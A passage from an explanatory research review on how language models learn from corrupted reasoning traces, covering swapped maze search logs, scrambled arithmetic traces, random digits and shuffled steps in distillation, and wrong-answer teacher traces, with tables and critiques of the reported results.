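| 50,000 Sokoban puzzles | 18.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 50,000 Wilson mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

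With 50,000 Wilson mazes, the model trained on a second shuffle of the traces scored 41.5%, compared with 51.6% for the first shuffle. This ten-point gap suggests that the later 3.4-point lead is effectively a tie. The advantage of swapped traces was more consistent on unfamiliar mazes. The model trained on correct traces solved 2.5% of Drunkard mazes, while the two trained on swapped traces solved 26.0% and 31.3%.

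In the early run with more data, the model trained on correct traces scored 31.9%, 38 points behind the model trained on swapped traces. That low score probably reflects inadequate training more than any harm from correct traces. The model had scored better with less data, and in the later version, after longer training, it reached 79.9% and nearly closed the gap.

Searchformer-style mazes show the reverse pattern. With 50,000 examples, swapping the traces halved accuracy on familiar mazes and cut it from 28.5% to 6.8% on Wilson mazes. With 500,000, the model trained on swapped traces was far ahead. This fits Lehnert and colleagues' findings about data. A correct log contains information about how to solve the maze, which matters most when examples are scarce. A model trained on swapped traces has to learn the path from the mazes and solutions, and 50,000 examples may be too few for these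 irregular mazes.

In Sokoban, the models trained on the two kinds of trace scored only 1.1% and 2.3%, much worse than the model trained without traces. The model trained on correct traces wrote no valid trace for any puzzle it solved. In the Sokoban experiments of Lehnert and colleagues, where the test puzzles weren't chosen to be longer than the training ones, a model trained on correct traces found optimal solutions to 90.8% of puzzles, compared with 86.8% for an answer-only model of the same size. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to write longer traces than of whether the traces need to be correct, although Valmeekam and colleagues take the similarity of the two scores as further evidence that a correct trace has no advantage.

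The last row of the table is for a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on logs of search steps, such as adding a node with certain coordinates to the open list, written as English sentences. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. Measured from that baseline, swapped traces kept 98% of the gain from correct ones, but answer-only training kept 99.7%, so the swapped traces did not help. On Drunkard mazes, they hurt performance. The model solved 38.1% after training on swapped traces, compared with 61.5% after answer-only training and 53.4% after training on correct traces.

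Valmeekam and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that their findings extend to pretrained models, but they note that Qwen3 may already have seen maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format. The experiment confirms that a pretrained model can give right answers after irrelevant traces, but it doesn't reproduce the large benefit over answer-only training that made the original result surprising. Puduppully and colleagues also found no such benefit in school arithmetic.

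### When correct training still gives invalid traces

Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still solved the maze. In the Searchformer-style experiment, between 7% and 19% of the solved mazes had an invalid trace. In the preprint, the model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes wrote valid traces for 95.2% of the Wilson mazes it solved, but for only one of the 25 Drunkard mazes it solved (4.0%). Long searches contained mistakes more often than short ones, as expected, since each record is another chance to make a mistake.

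Valmeekam and colleagues found the same in models they hadn't trained. They ran their checker on Lehnert and colleagues' models and found many correct solutions after invalid traces at every size from 15 to 175 million parameters. Fewer than 1% of the traces in those models' training data were incorrect, so the models can't simply have copied the errors.

In about 7% of responses from the model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces, and 8% from its Wilson counterpart, the trace obeyed every rule of A\* but the solution didn't match the path in the trace. In those cases at least, the model didn't take its answer from the trace.

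Valmeekam and colleagues' figures for the Searchformer-style model suggest a stronger link between valid traces and correct solutions than the loose one they describe. Combining the model's error counts with its scores across the five maze types shows that the solution was correct at least 83% of the time when the trace followed all the rules, and at most 11% of the time when it broke one. This doesn't prove that the model relied on the trace, because hard mazes could be causing both the broken traces and the wrong solutions. But checking only the trace would have predicted fairly well whether the solution was correct.

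The repeat run from different starting weights is probably consistent with this. Its reported validity among solved Wilson mazes is only 42.6%, down from 89.0%, but its accuracy on Wilson mazes was 43.3%, and on all five maze types the validity figure is just below the accuracy. The validity figures are therefore probably shares of all responses rather than of solved mazes, which would mean that between 91% and 98% of the correct solutions had valid traces.

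### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Real training data is more likely to mix good and bad traces than to contain only bad ones, so Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Models trained on these mixtures solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes, respectively. All three scores are higher than the preprint's 50.1% for fully correct traces and 51.6% for fully swapped ones, but the models trained on mixtures also trained somewhat longer, so this doesn't show that mixing helps.

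They then trained these models further with GRPO, using 16 attempts per maze, and accuracy rose in all three. For Wilson mazes, the next table shows the share of all test mazes solved with a valid trace and the share solved with an invalid one, before and after this training.

| Traces swapped beforehand | Solved with a valid trace | Solved with an invalid trace | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
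| A quarter | 54.9% → 75.8% | 9.8% → 6.7% | 64.7% → 82.5% |
| Half | 50.2% → 64.7% | 11.6% → 23.2% | 61.8% → 87.9% |
| Three quarters | 18.2% → 12.0% | 41.8% → 79.2% | 60.0% → 91.2% |

When most of the original traces were correct, reinforcement learning mainly produced more solutions with valid traces. When most had been swapped for traces from other mazes, all of the improvement came from solutions with invalid traces, and this model ended up the most accurate of the three. GRPO reinforces even an irrelevant trace if the answer is right, so it may strengthen whichever way of answering already succeeds most often.

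Validity can also fall in a model that has never seen a swapped trace. After GRPO, the model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces solved more mazes, but the share of its solved Wilson mazes with valid traces dropped from 89.0% to 52.1%. The model also became better at producing a complete log but worse at keeping track of the search. Over all test mazes, the share of traces that broke the format fell from 31% to 22%, while the share whose first error was exploring a square missing from the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

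GRPO did not have this effect on the model trained on correct Wilson traces, where the share of all responses with an error-free trace rose from 42.6% to 47.8%. An outcome reward can raise or lower trace validity, depending on whether valid traces help the model reach the goal.

### Long traces for easy mazes

Developers often treat a longer trace as a sign that a model has put more work into a harder problem. A companion study, *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), tested this on a model that was trained on correct traces from 500,000 Wilson mazes and solved 80% of new ones. The study measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A\* needs, and compared the length of the model's trace with the length of the real A\* log.

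The easiest test used mazes with no walls inside a large central area. In one of these mazes, the goal is four moves from the start and A\* finishes after 25 records, or 125 tokens. The model solved only 5 of 100 such mazes. On some, it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a solution.

On Wilson mazes, the model's traces tended to be longer when the real logs were longer, but this relation disappeared on Searchformer-style mazes. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it requires, and that the relation on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall.

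The failure in open space is good evidence that a long trace needn't mean a hard problem. The evidence for recall is weaker, because it comes from scatter plots and from maze types the model mostly couldn't solve. A model that can't run A\* on a type of maze won't stop where A\* would, so its trace length there is little evidence of how it behaves on mazes it can solve. Palod and colleagues extend their warning to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 but didn't test any. Those models learn from far more varied problems and also train with reinforcement learning.

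## Swapped and scrambled traces in checkable school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues found that training on swapped traces did not help models solve school word problems. Models trained on them answered most problems correctly, but a model trained without traces did slightly better. On problems longer than those in training, only correct or lightly scrambled traces helped much. Traces with a scrambled opening could help as much as correct ones, although none of the traces written by models trained on them passed the checker.

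### Word problems with a known structure

The problems come from iGSM, a generator of synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study how small models learn school mathematics. Every problem is about things that contain other things, such as schools that contain classrooms, which contain backpacks. The generator first decides how the quantities depend on one another. It then writes one sentence per relation, puts the sentences in random order and adds a question. Because it records the relations, a program can check every step of a solution.

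A model can't solve many of these problems by memorising solutions, because problems with fifteen operations have at least 7 billion different solution templates, ignoring differences in names, numbers and sentence order. Each model in the main experiments trained on about 51 million problems.

In one problem from Puduppully and colleagues, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of the intestine) and as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The task is to find how many organs each salt marsh has.

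| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 39 becomes 16, and 336 becomes 14. Every value stays between 0 and 22, so the models don't fail just because they are bad at multiplying large numbers.

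The dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity calculated from it. Here, arrows run from ilea per manatee to both manatees per marsh and organs per manatee, and the chain continues to organs per marsh. A correct trace calculates every quantity needed to answer the question, each after its inputs. No path of arrows leads from the walruses to the answer, so the trace should leave them out. The problem never mentions organs per manatee, so the model has to classify ilea and salivary glands as organs and add their counts.

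Difficulty is the number of operations in the needed part of the graph. If quantity a has $t_a$ inputs, counting any constant in its equation as an input, the total is

$$\text{operations} = \sum_a \max(1,\; t_a - 1)$$

Adding four quantities together takes three operations, while stating a number or copying one counts as a single operation. The manatee problem has five.

A trace defines each quantity in its own sentence and gives it a one-letter name, as in "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18." The checker confirms that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses the inputs specified by the graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. A single error makes the trace invalid.

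### Swapped traces on short and long problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 12 layers and 124 million parameters from random weights on problems with up to fifteen operations. The models differed only in the traces they trained on. In the next table, the "mixed" row covers a test set of 4,096 new problems with one to fifteen operations, and the second column gives the share of that set at each length. Scores for fifteen or more operations each come from a separate set of 4,096 problems.

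| Operations | Share of mixed set | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 7.9% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 100.0% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 100.0% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 12 | 3.1% | 100.0% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | none | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | none | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
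| Mixed, 1 to 15 | all | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |

The 81.7% average depends heavily on short problems. The generator can choose the number of operations by drawing two random numbers and using the smaller, which makes training faster but makes long problems rare. Nearly half of the problems in the mixed test set need four operations or fewer, and only 13 of the 4,096 need fifteen. If every length from one to fifteen had been equally common, the model trained on swapped traces would have averaged about 63% and the model trained without traces about 71%.

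On problems longer than those in training, both models scored about as well as a program that always answers zero. That program gets about 15% right because any product with a zero factor is zero, and that zero can carry through later calculations. Nearly all the skill on these longer problems therefore came from correct traces.

Models trained on swapped traces never beat models trained without traces at any length, and at ten operations they were 22 points worse, possibly because they spend most of their training learning to write irrelevant sentences, while models without traces train only on answers. Using swapped traces with the same number of operations as the problem made no difference (81.4%), and a second training run with ordinary swapped traces reached 79.9%.

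Sample outputs suggest that the traces were little more than filler. For a problem about shark bones and another about animals in a newt enclosure, the model wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, in which every value was 0, and then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. Such a trace can't carry intermediate results, so the model has to do the whole calculation within its layers.

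That fits the steep drop between five and eleven operations. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in small transformers that had to combine a sequence of elements without writing out intermediate steps. A two-layer network could track about 8 elements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110.

The shortage of long problems in training may also have hurt the models without useful traces. But the model trained on correct traces had the same mix of problems and still solved 98.8% of those with fifteen operations. Long problems mostly use the same kinds of step as short ones, so a model that writes out its steps can learn them from short problems.

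### The difference from mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, whereas on the school mathematics problems the model trained without traces was already ahead. Swapped traces also worked well on some unfamiliar types of maze but failed on longer word problems.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the two tests make problems harder in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout but the same grid size. A harder word problem needs more calculations in sequence, and the content of the trace matters more once the model can no longer do them all in a single pass.

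This is a plausible explanation of the results on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't explain why answer-only training scored 10.0% on familiar mazes and 87.6% on familiar word problems. Part of that gap probably exists because next-token prediction teaches paths poorly, which swapped traces could somehow make up for. In school arithmetic, answer-only training already works on short problems, and swapped traces can't supply the intermediate results that long problems need.

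### Scrambling the opening of a trace

In another series of experiments, Puduppully and colleagues took the opening sentences of each trace and scrambled all their tokens together as one block. At the 30% setting, the first two of the manatee trace's five sentences become a string that begins "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum".

The percentages refer to sentences, and the block always ends at the end of a sentence, so the share of tokens affected is different.

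| Sentences scrambled | Tokens scrambled | Mixed, 1 to 15 | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
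| No trace | not applicable | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did not reduce accuracy. The model trained on these traces scored slightly higher at 23 operations than the one trained on correct traces, but the gap is too small to be meaningful, since two models trained on correct traces with the same recipe differed by ten points there.

The 30% setting clearly lowered accuracy on long problems but was still far better than no trace. At fifteen operations, the model scored 74.9%, or 69.4% in a second training run, compared with 24.7% without a trace. The drop from the 10% setting looks surprisingly large, since the share of scrambled tokens rose only from 21% to 29%. Those token shares are probably averages dominated by short traces, which have at least one whole sentence scrambled even at 10%. In a trace with fifteen sentences, the 10% setting would scramble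 about two sentences and the 30% setting about five.

With 50% of the sentences scrambled, the model still did better than with no trace within the training range (42.9% against 24.7% at fifteen operations), but it had no advantage beyond that range. Scrambling 75% or more was worse than having no trace. On problems beyond the training range, these models mostly failed to stop writing, so their near-zero scores there mainly reflect missing answers and don't measure how much they could have worked out. But full scrambling also lowered the score on the mixed set by 21 points, and performance fell even on problems with two or three operations.

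Scrambled traces, unlike swapped ones, still contain the right numbers. In one problem that the 30% model solved correctly, the trace opened with an unreadable block that included the numbers 13 and 22 and the letters B and K. The readable part then used B as 13 and K as 22, the correct values of two quantities that the trace had never properly defined. In another problem, the model used 5 where it needed 19, though both numbers were in that trace's unreadable block. Every later step was arithmetically right, but because of the error the model answered 19 instead of 10.

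In these examples, the model looks as if it retrieves values from the block, though it might also recalculate them from the problem. Either way, the opening is the easiest part of the trace to do without, because it has to start with quantities that depend on few or no others, and the answer-only results show that this network can do several such operations without writing them down. Scrambling the last sentences instead would be a harder test. The checker also rejects a trace for one unreadable sentence even if the rest is correct, so the lack of valid traces is less striking than it sounds.

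### Right answers after invalid traces

The model trained only on correct traces also wrote invalid ones. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at fifteen operations, 7.5% at twenty and 31.6% at twenty-three. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, so their accuracy scores couldn't have shown this gap between correct answers and valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar decline in trace validity in the mazes, from 88% of solved mazes within the training range to 52% on the longest searches.

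At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Of these traces, 366 had errors that a checker could find without looking at the problem, mostly formulas that didn't parse. The other 384 had consistent names and correct arithmetic, so they would have passed a check of the equations alone, but they didn't match the problem's dependency graph.

In 234 of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, for example because both quantities were 0. In another 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero, which removed the error. With only 23 possible values and many zeros, such coincidences are much more common than in ordinary mathematics. The 31.6% therefore isn't a good estimate of how often models reach right answers through bad steps elsewhere, and it doesn't show that this model ignored its trace.

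In Puduppully and colleagues' counts, validity still predicted accuracy well. At 23 operations, the answer was correct 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% of the time after an invalid one. A valid trace can still lead to a wrong answer because the checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. In one zoo problem, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile, and the checker accepted the step because all the required quantities were there.

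The decline in validity was stable across training runs, but it may depend on how well the model handles long problems. Puduppully and colleagues' main model produced both a valid trace and a correct answer on 39.7% of 23-operation problems, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% with the same recipe. Doubling the length of training raised the 39.7% only to 41.3%, so too little training probably does not explain the whole gap.

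### Do short solutions show planning?

Correct iGSM traces contain no unnecessary steps, and models trained on them almost never write any. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the model plans which quantities it needs before it starts writing. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors, and these usually predicted correctly, before the model wrote the first step, whether the solution would need a given quantity.

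Puduppully and colleagues first tested whether the models had learned this brevity from their training data. They trained a model on valid traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At fifteen operations, only 40.2% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. The longer traces lowered accuracy at fifteen operations to 86.5% but raised it at twenty-three from 58.0% to 68.7%, probably because the model had been trained to write more steps than minimal traces require.

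In every training problem, the question asks about the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, so a model that always works towards the end will seem to be choosing only the steps it needs. When the question was changed to ask about a randomly chosen quantity, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at twenty operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were ones that the original question would have needed, so the model was partly following a habit of working towards the end of the graph.

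That is good evidence against treating a short solution as proof of planning. But more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed, so the model usually adapted to the new question. The tests also examine only what the model writes, so they don't rule out the planning that Ye and colleagues inferred from the network's internal vectors.

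## Random digits and reordered steps in long mathematical reasoning

Li and colleagues studied corrupted traces using a large pretrained model and real competition mathematics problems. The model kept most of the improvement it gained from intact traces when they replaced 70% of the digits in its training traces with random ones, but very little when they put the steps in random order. Their February 2025 preprint is subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The subtitle overstates the finding, because changing the order of the steps also changes what they mean.

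### What each change does to a trace

Li and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 outputs from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model also from Alibaba. They selected outputs with correct final answers to hard competition problems. Each training example has a long reasoning trace, which includes attempted approaches, expressions of doubt and restarts, followed by a solution block with a clear explanation and the answer.

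They then made altered versions of this set and trained a separate copy of the student on each. To change the steps, they had another language model split each trace wherever the reasoning changed direction, for instance to check a result or try another method. One step can therefore contain a whole calculation, and shuffling the steps keeps the lines within each step in order.

The next table shows each change applied to a made-up trace for the pencil problem. In the original trace, the model first adds the pencils sold, then corrects itself. Slashes separate the steps.

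| Change | Reasoning trace | Solution block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 9 = 33. / Wait, selling leaves fewer, so 24 − 9 = 15. / Let me check: 15 + 9 = 24. | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Wrong answer | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 9 = 33. / Let me check: 33 − 9 = 24. | 24 + 9 = 33 |
| 70% of digits random | 4 × 1 = 84, and 27 + 3 = 53. / Wait, selling leaves fewer, so 60 − 9 = 72. / Let me check: 38 + 1 = 94. | not stated |
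| Keywords removed | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 9 = 33. / Selling leaves fewer, so 24 − 9 = 15. / 15 + 9 = 24. | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Steps shuffled | Wait, selling leaves fewer, so 24 − 9 = 15. / Let me check: 15 + 9 = 24. / 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 9 = 33. | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Steps deleted | (empty) | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Steps inserted | Alternatively, use the triangle's height. / Case 2: both dice are even. / But n can't be negative. | 24 − 9 = 15 |

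The wrong-answer traces are QwQ's failed attempts at problems, so the solution block is wrong too. The keywords are phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Let me check". Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they removed only these phrases or the whole sentences containing them. Inserted steps replace the original ones and come from correct traces for other problems. All three changes to the steps leave the solution block correct, but Li and colleagues don't specify whether they also randomized the digits there.

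### Small gains on small tests

The averages below cover four benchmarks: MATH500 (500 problems), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), and two American school competitions, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and AIME 2024 (30 questions).

| Training traces | AIME questions right, of 30 | Average on four benchmarks | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 54.2% | 0% |
| Correct | 12 | 66.3% | 100% |
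| Wrong answers | 9 | 63.1% | 74% |
| 20% of digits random | 9 | 64.5% | 85% |
| 50% of digits random | 11 | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 9 | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 0 | 2.7% | −426% |
| All keywords removed | 10 | 63.0% | 73% |
| All steps shuffled | 7 | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps deleted | 4 | 49.5% | −39% |
| All steps inserted | 3 | 44.5% | −80% |

The model trained on wrong answers loses about a quarter of the gain from training on correct traces. Li and colleagues describe this 3.2-point difference as "only 3.2% lower." Randomizing 70% of the digits loses more than a third of the gain.

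These shares use the recalculated untrained score of 54.2%. With the printed 56.7%, training on wrong answers would keep 67% of the gain and training on traces with 70% random digits would keep 55%, while training on shuffled steps would leave the model slightly worse than no training. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version published that November, still uses 56.7% in one chart but shows 54.1% for the same model in another.

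The scores are also noisy. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 0.8 points in the average. The correct-answer and wrong-answer models differ by three AIME questions, which account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between their averages. Removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing 50% (65.9%), which makes no sense if the keywords caused the difference. The published version adds that each model was trained only once.

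Li and colleagues also trained the student on 7,000 and 17,000 correct QwQ outputs, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, and the averages ranged from 62.0% to 66.5%. These runs aren't exact repeats, because the sets were larger and the bigger one included programming problems, but they give a rough idea of how much scores vary when the traces are correct. Every model trained on wrong answers, partly random digits or traces without keywords scored within that range or very close to it, while the models trained on fully shuffled, deleted or inserted steps scored well below it. The contrast between the two groups is therefore more reliable than any of the individual shares.

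The effect of random digits is clearer on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which have more questions. The model keeps 86% of the gain from training when 20% of the digits are random, 67% when 50% are, and 52% when 70% are. It keeps 80% when trained on wrong answers, and shuffling all the steps leaves it slightly below its score before training.

### The gain comes from the long traces

The experiments have no answer-only baseline, but the model trained with all steps deleted is close to one. It trained on the same problems and correct solution blocks, without the traces, and its average score fell below the untrained model's. So practice with the questions or the answer format doesn't explain the gain from correct traces.

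Li and colleagues also trained the student on ordinary short solutions from a public dataset, and its average fell to 43.8%. These correct short solutions were far worse training material than long traces that ended in wrong answers.

Length is part of the difference. On MATH500, the untrained model wrote 684 tokens per answer on average, the model trained on correct traces about 3,600, and the one trained without traces 482. But longer outputs alone don't ensure a higher score. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote about 5,600 tokens and used checking phrases twice as often as the model trained on correct traces, but its MATH500 score was three points below the untrained model's.

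The model trained on traces with irrelevant steps inserted wrote between 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on all four benchmarks, whether the questions were easy or hard. The model trained on correct traces wrote nearly four times as much on AIME as on MATH500. Training on irrelevant steps may therefore have taught the model to imitate the form of long reasoning, but not to adjust its length to the difficulty of the question.

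This model still solved 77% of MATH500. The solution block in its training data contained a correct step-by-step explanation, so the model could work through problems there without any help from the irrelevant steps. Its average of 44.5% is close to the 43.8% from training on short solutions, as one would expect if the trace contributed nothing.

### Why 70% random digits differ so much from 100%

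Accuracy falls by only 2.5 points between 20% and 70% random digits, then collapses to 2.7% when all of them are random. Simple probability offers an explanation. If a share q of the digits is replaced with random ones, each equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the chance that a position still holds the right digit is

$$P(\text{right digit}) = (1-q) + \frac{q}{10}$$

while the chance of any particular wrong digit is q/10. At q = 0.7, these are 37% and 7%. The right digit is still more than five times as common as any one wrong digit, so a model that learns these probabilities and writes the most likely digit will write the right one. At q = 1, every digit has the same 10% chance and the training data contains no information about which is right.

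The calculation is idealised, because the model predicts each digit from earlier ones that are also partly random. But Qwen2.5 could already do arithmetic before this training, which should help it recover the right digits. The 70% condition is therefore closer to training on correct calculations with noise added than to training on false mathematics. The traces also contain more than digits. One long trace printed in the paper replaces log n with x and factors an expression into x(2 − x), and most of that algebra would still be readable with random digits.

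The all-random condition is the strictest test of whether content matters, because it preserves every word, every checking phrase and the order of the steps. The model trained on it had the lowest score in the study, which is evidence that structure is not all that matters.

However, the final answers in the training data probably contained random digits too. A model trained on correct solution blocks without any trace averaged 49.5%, so useless traces alone shouldn't reduce the score to 2.7%, but training a model to write random digits in its answers would. The 2.7% result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, and the published version leaves this result out.

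### Step order is part of the content

The shuffled pencil trace shows the problem with separating structure from content. In the original, the model gets 33, notices the mistake and corrects it to 15. After shuffling, the correction and the check of the result come before the mistake, and the trace ends with 33. The sentences are unchanged, but the trace now supports a different answer from the one in the solution block.

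Shuffling also causes trouble for a model that writes one token at a time, because the model has to learn to write a number before calculating it. For example, the step with 24 − 9 now comes before the one that works out 24. More than 92% of the outputs from the student trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The outputs also referred to calculations and cases that didn't exist.

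*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using this weakness to stop others from training on a model's traces. It moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that leads to it. People can still follow the text, perhaps more easily. But a student model would have to learn to state each conclusion before doing the work, which is hard within a single pass.

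Cutting a trace short can also make it incoherent, even when the remaining sentences are correct and in order. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), models that learned to operate websites from a teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5% of test tasks, compared with 33.6% for those trained with no reasoning. Cutting off each block of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%. The suggested explanation is that the student learns to stop in the middle of a thought, which may be worse than acting without writing any reasoning.

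The amount of damage matters as well as the type. When Li and colleagues changed only a third of the steps, the average was 62.3% for shuffling, 62.3% for deletion and 63.7% for insertion, about the same as with wrong answers or 70% random digits. The sharp contrast between these changes to the steps and wrong answers or random digits appears only when most or all of the steps are changed, and there is no common scale for comparing shuffling every step with randomising 70% of the digits.

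The results do support the claim that fine-tuning tolerates many local errors as long as most steps still follow from earlier ones. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Deleting parts of 5% to 20% of the training steps, or replacing them with random symbols, did not significantly reduce accuracy.

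### Accuracy can hide a change of method

A model could tolerate wrong steps by learning the right ones anyway, or by learning to ignore them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, separated these possibilities in small transformers trained from random weights. Each example was a short calculation with a single intermediate step, such as

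$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

where the arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. In a chosen share of the 2 million training examples, they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct answer. They also corrupted some of the questions in the same way.

After training, the researchers changed the intermediate number and checked whether the answer changed with it. When few steps in the training data were wrong, the models calculated the answer from the altered step. Once the number of wrong steps passed a threshold, which depended on how many questions were also corrupted, the models mostly ignored the step and worked out the answer directly from the question.

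Below the threshold, the models kept using the step even though ignoring it would have fitted the training data slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, since computing the answer from the step takes one operation and computing it from the question takes two. The models relied on the step more when the questions required three operations instead of two.

This suggests that a large model solving competition problems is likely to keep using its trace, because it can't easily work out the answers in a single pass. But these were tiny networks with only one intermediate step. Li and colleagues measured accuracy without altering the trained student's traces, so their scores can't show whether training on random digits made the student rely less on the numbers it wrote.

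### Different meanings of "structure"

Li and colleagues' definition of structure includes reflection, checking and backtracking in an order that makes sense. They conclude from the deletion experiment that a student model needs examples of dead ends and recovery, not just clean solutions. Other researchers define structure differently, and their results don't all agree.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, represent each trace as a graph of steps and calculate the share of steps in abandoned branches. Across ten reasoning models, a lower share predicted correct answers more consistently than a shorter trace or less checking. Picking the one of 64 attempts with the lowest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% compared with picking at random.

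Feng and colleagues also removed abandoned branches from the traces and let the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time when the trace included its last failed branch, and 23.8% of the time when that branch was removed. They conclude that failed attempts continue to influence a model after it has backtracked. But all the original traces had ended in wrong answers, so returning to an earlier point might have helped regardless of what was removed.

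Feng and colleagues' results show that backtracking isn't good in itself, but they don't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because Feng and colleagues changed traces at test time, not in training. A student model may need dead ends in its training data to learn how to recover from them, even if each dead end makes success on that attempt less likely.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts traces into trees and also finds that length alone predicts success poorly. In *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of links between steps. Lippmann and Yang (2025) give more importance to style in *Style over Substance*. They wrote synthetic traces that imitated the structure and wording of successful reasoning, and student models trained on these did about as well as those trained on real traces. This seems to conflict with Li and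 colleagues' finding that removing keywords hurt performance only slightly, but a trace without words such as "Wait" can keep many other features of its style.

Li and colleagues ran all their corruption experiments with one student and one teacher, both from Alibaba, and they warn in the published version that their conclusions may not apply to distillation on a much larger scale. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that QwQ's traces are much less effective for students from other model families. Even with correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gains varied widely between students. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 34.1% to 63.1%, but Google's Gemma2-27B rose only from 25.6% to 33.0% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 2.3% to 12.3%. A wrong digit probably does less harm to a student that can already do most of the mathematics than to one that has to learn it from the traces.

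## Teacher traces that end in the wrong answer

Yu and colleagues trained student models only on traces that ended in the wrong answer, which developers usually discard, and the students improved at mathematics 94.7% as much as they did with correct traces. Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar but weaker effect in a single student. Neither result shows that models can learn from meaningless reasoning, because a trace that ends in the wrong answer can still be mostly right, and traces that are wrong throughout do much more harm.

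### One mistake in a sound derivation

One of the problems given to Yu and colleagues' teacher asks for the value of

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

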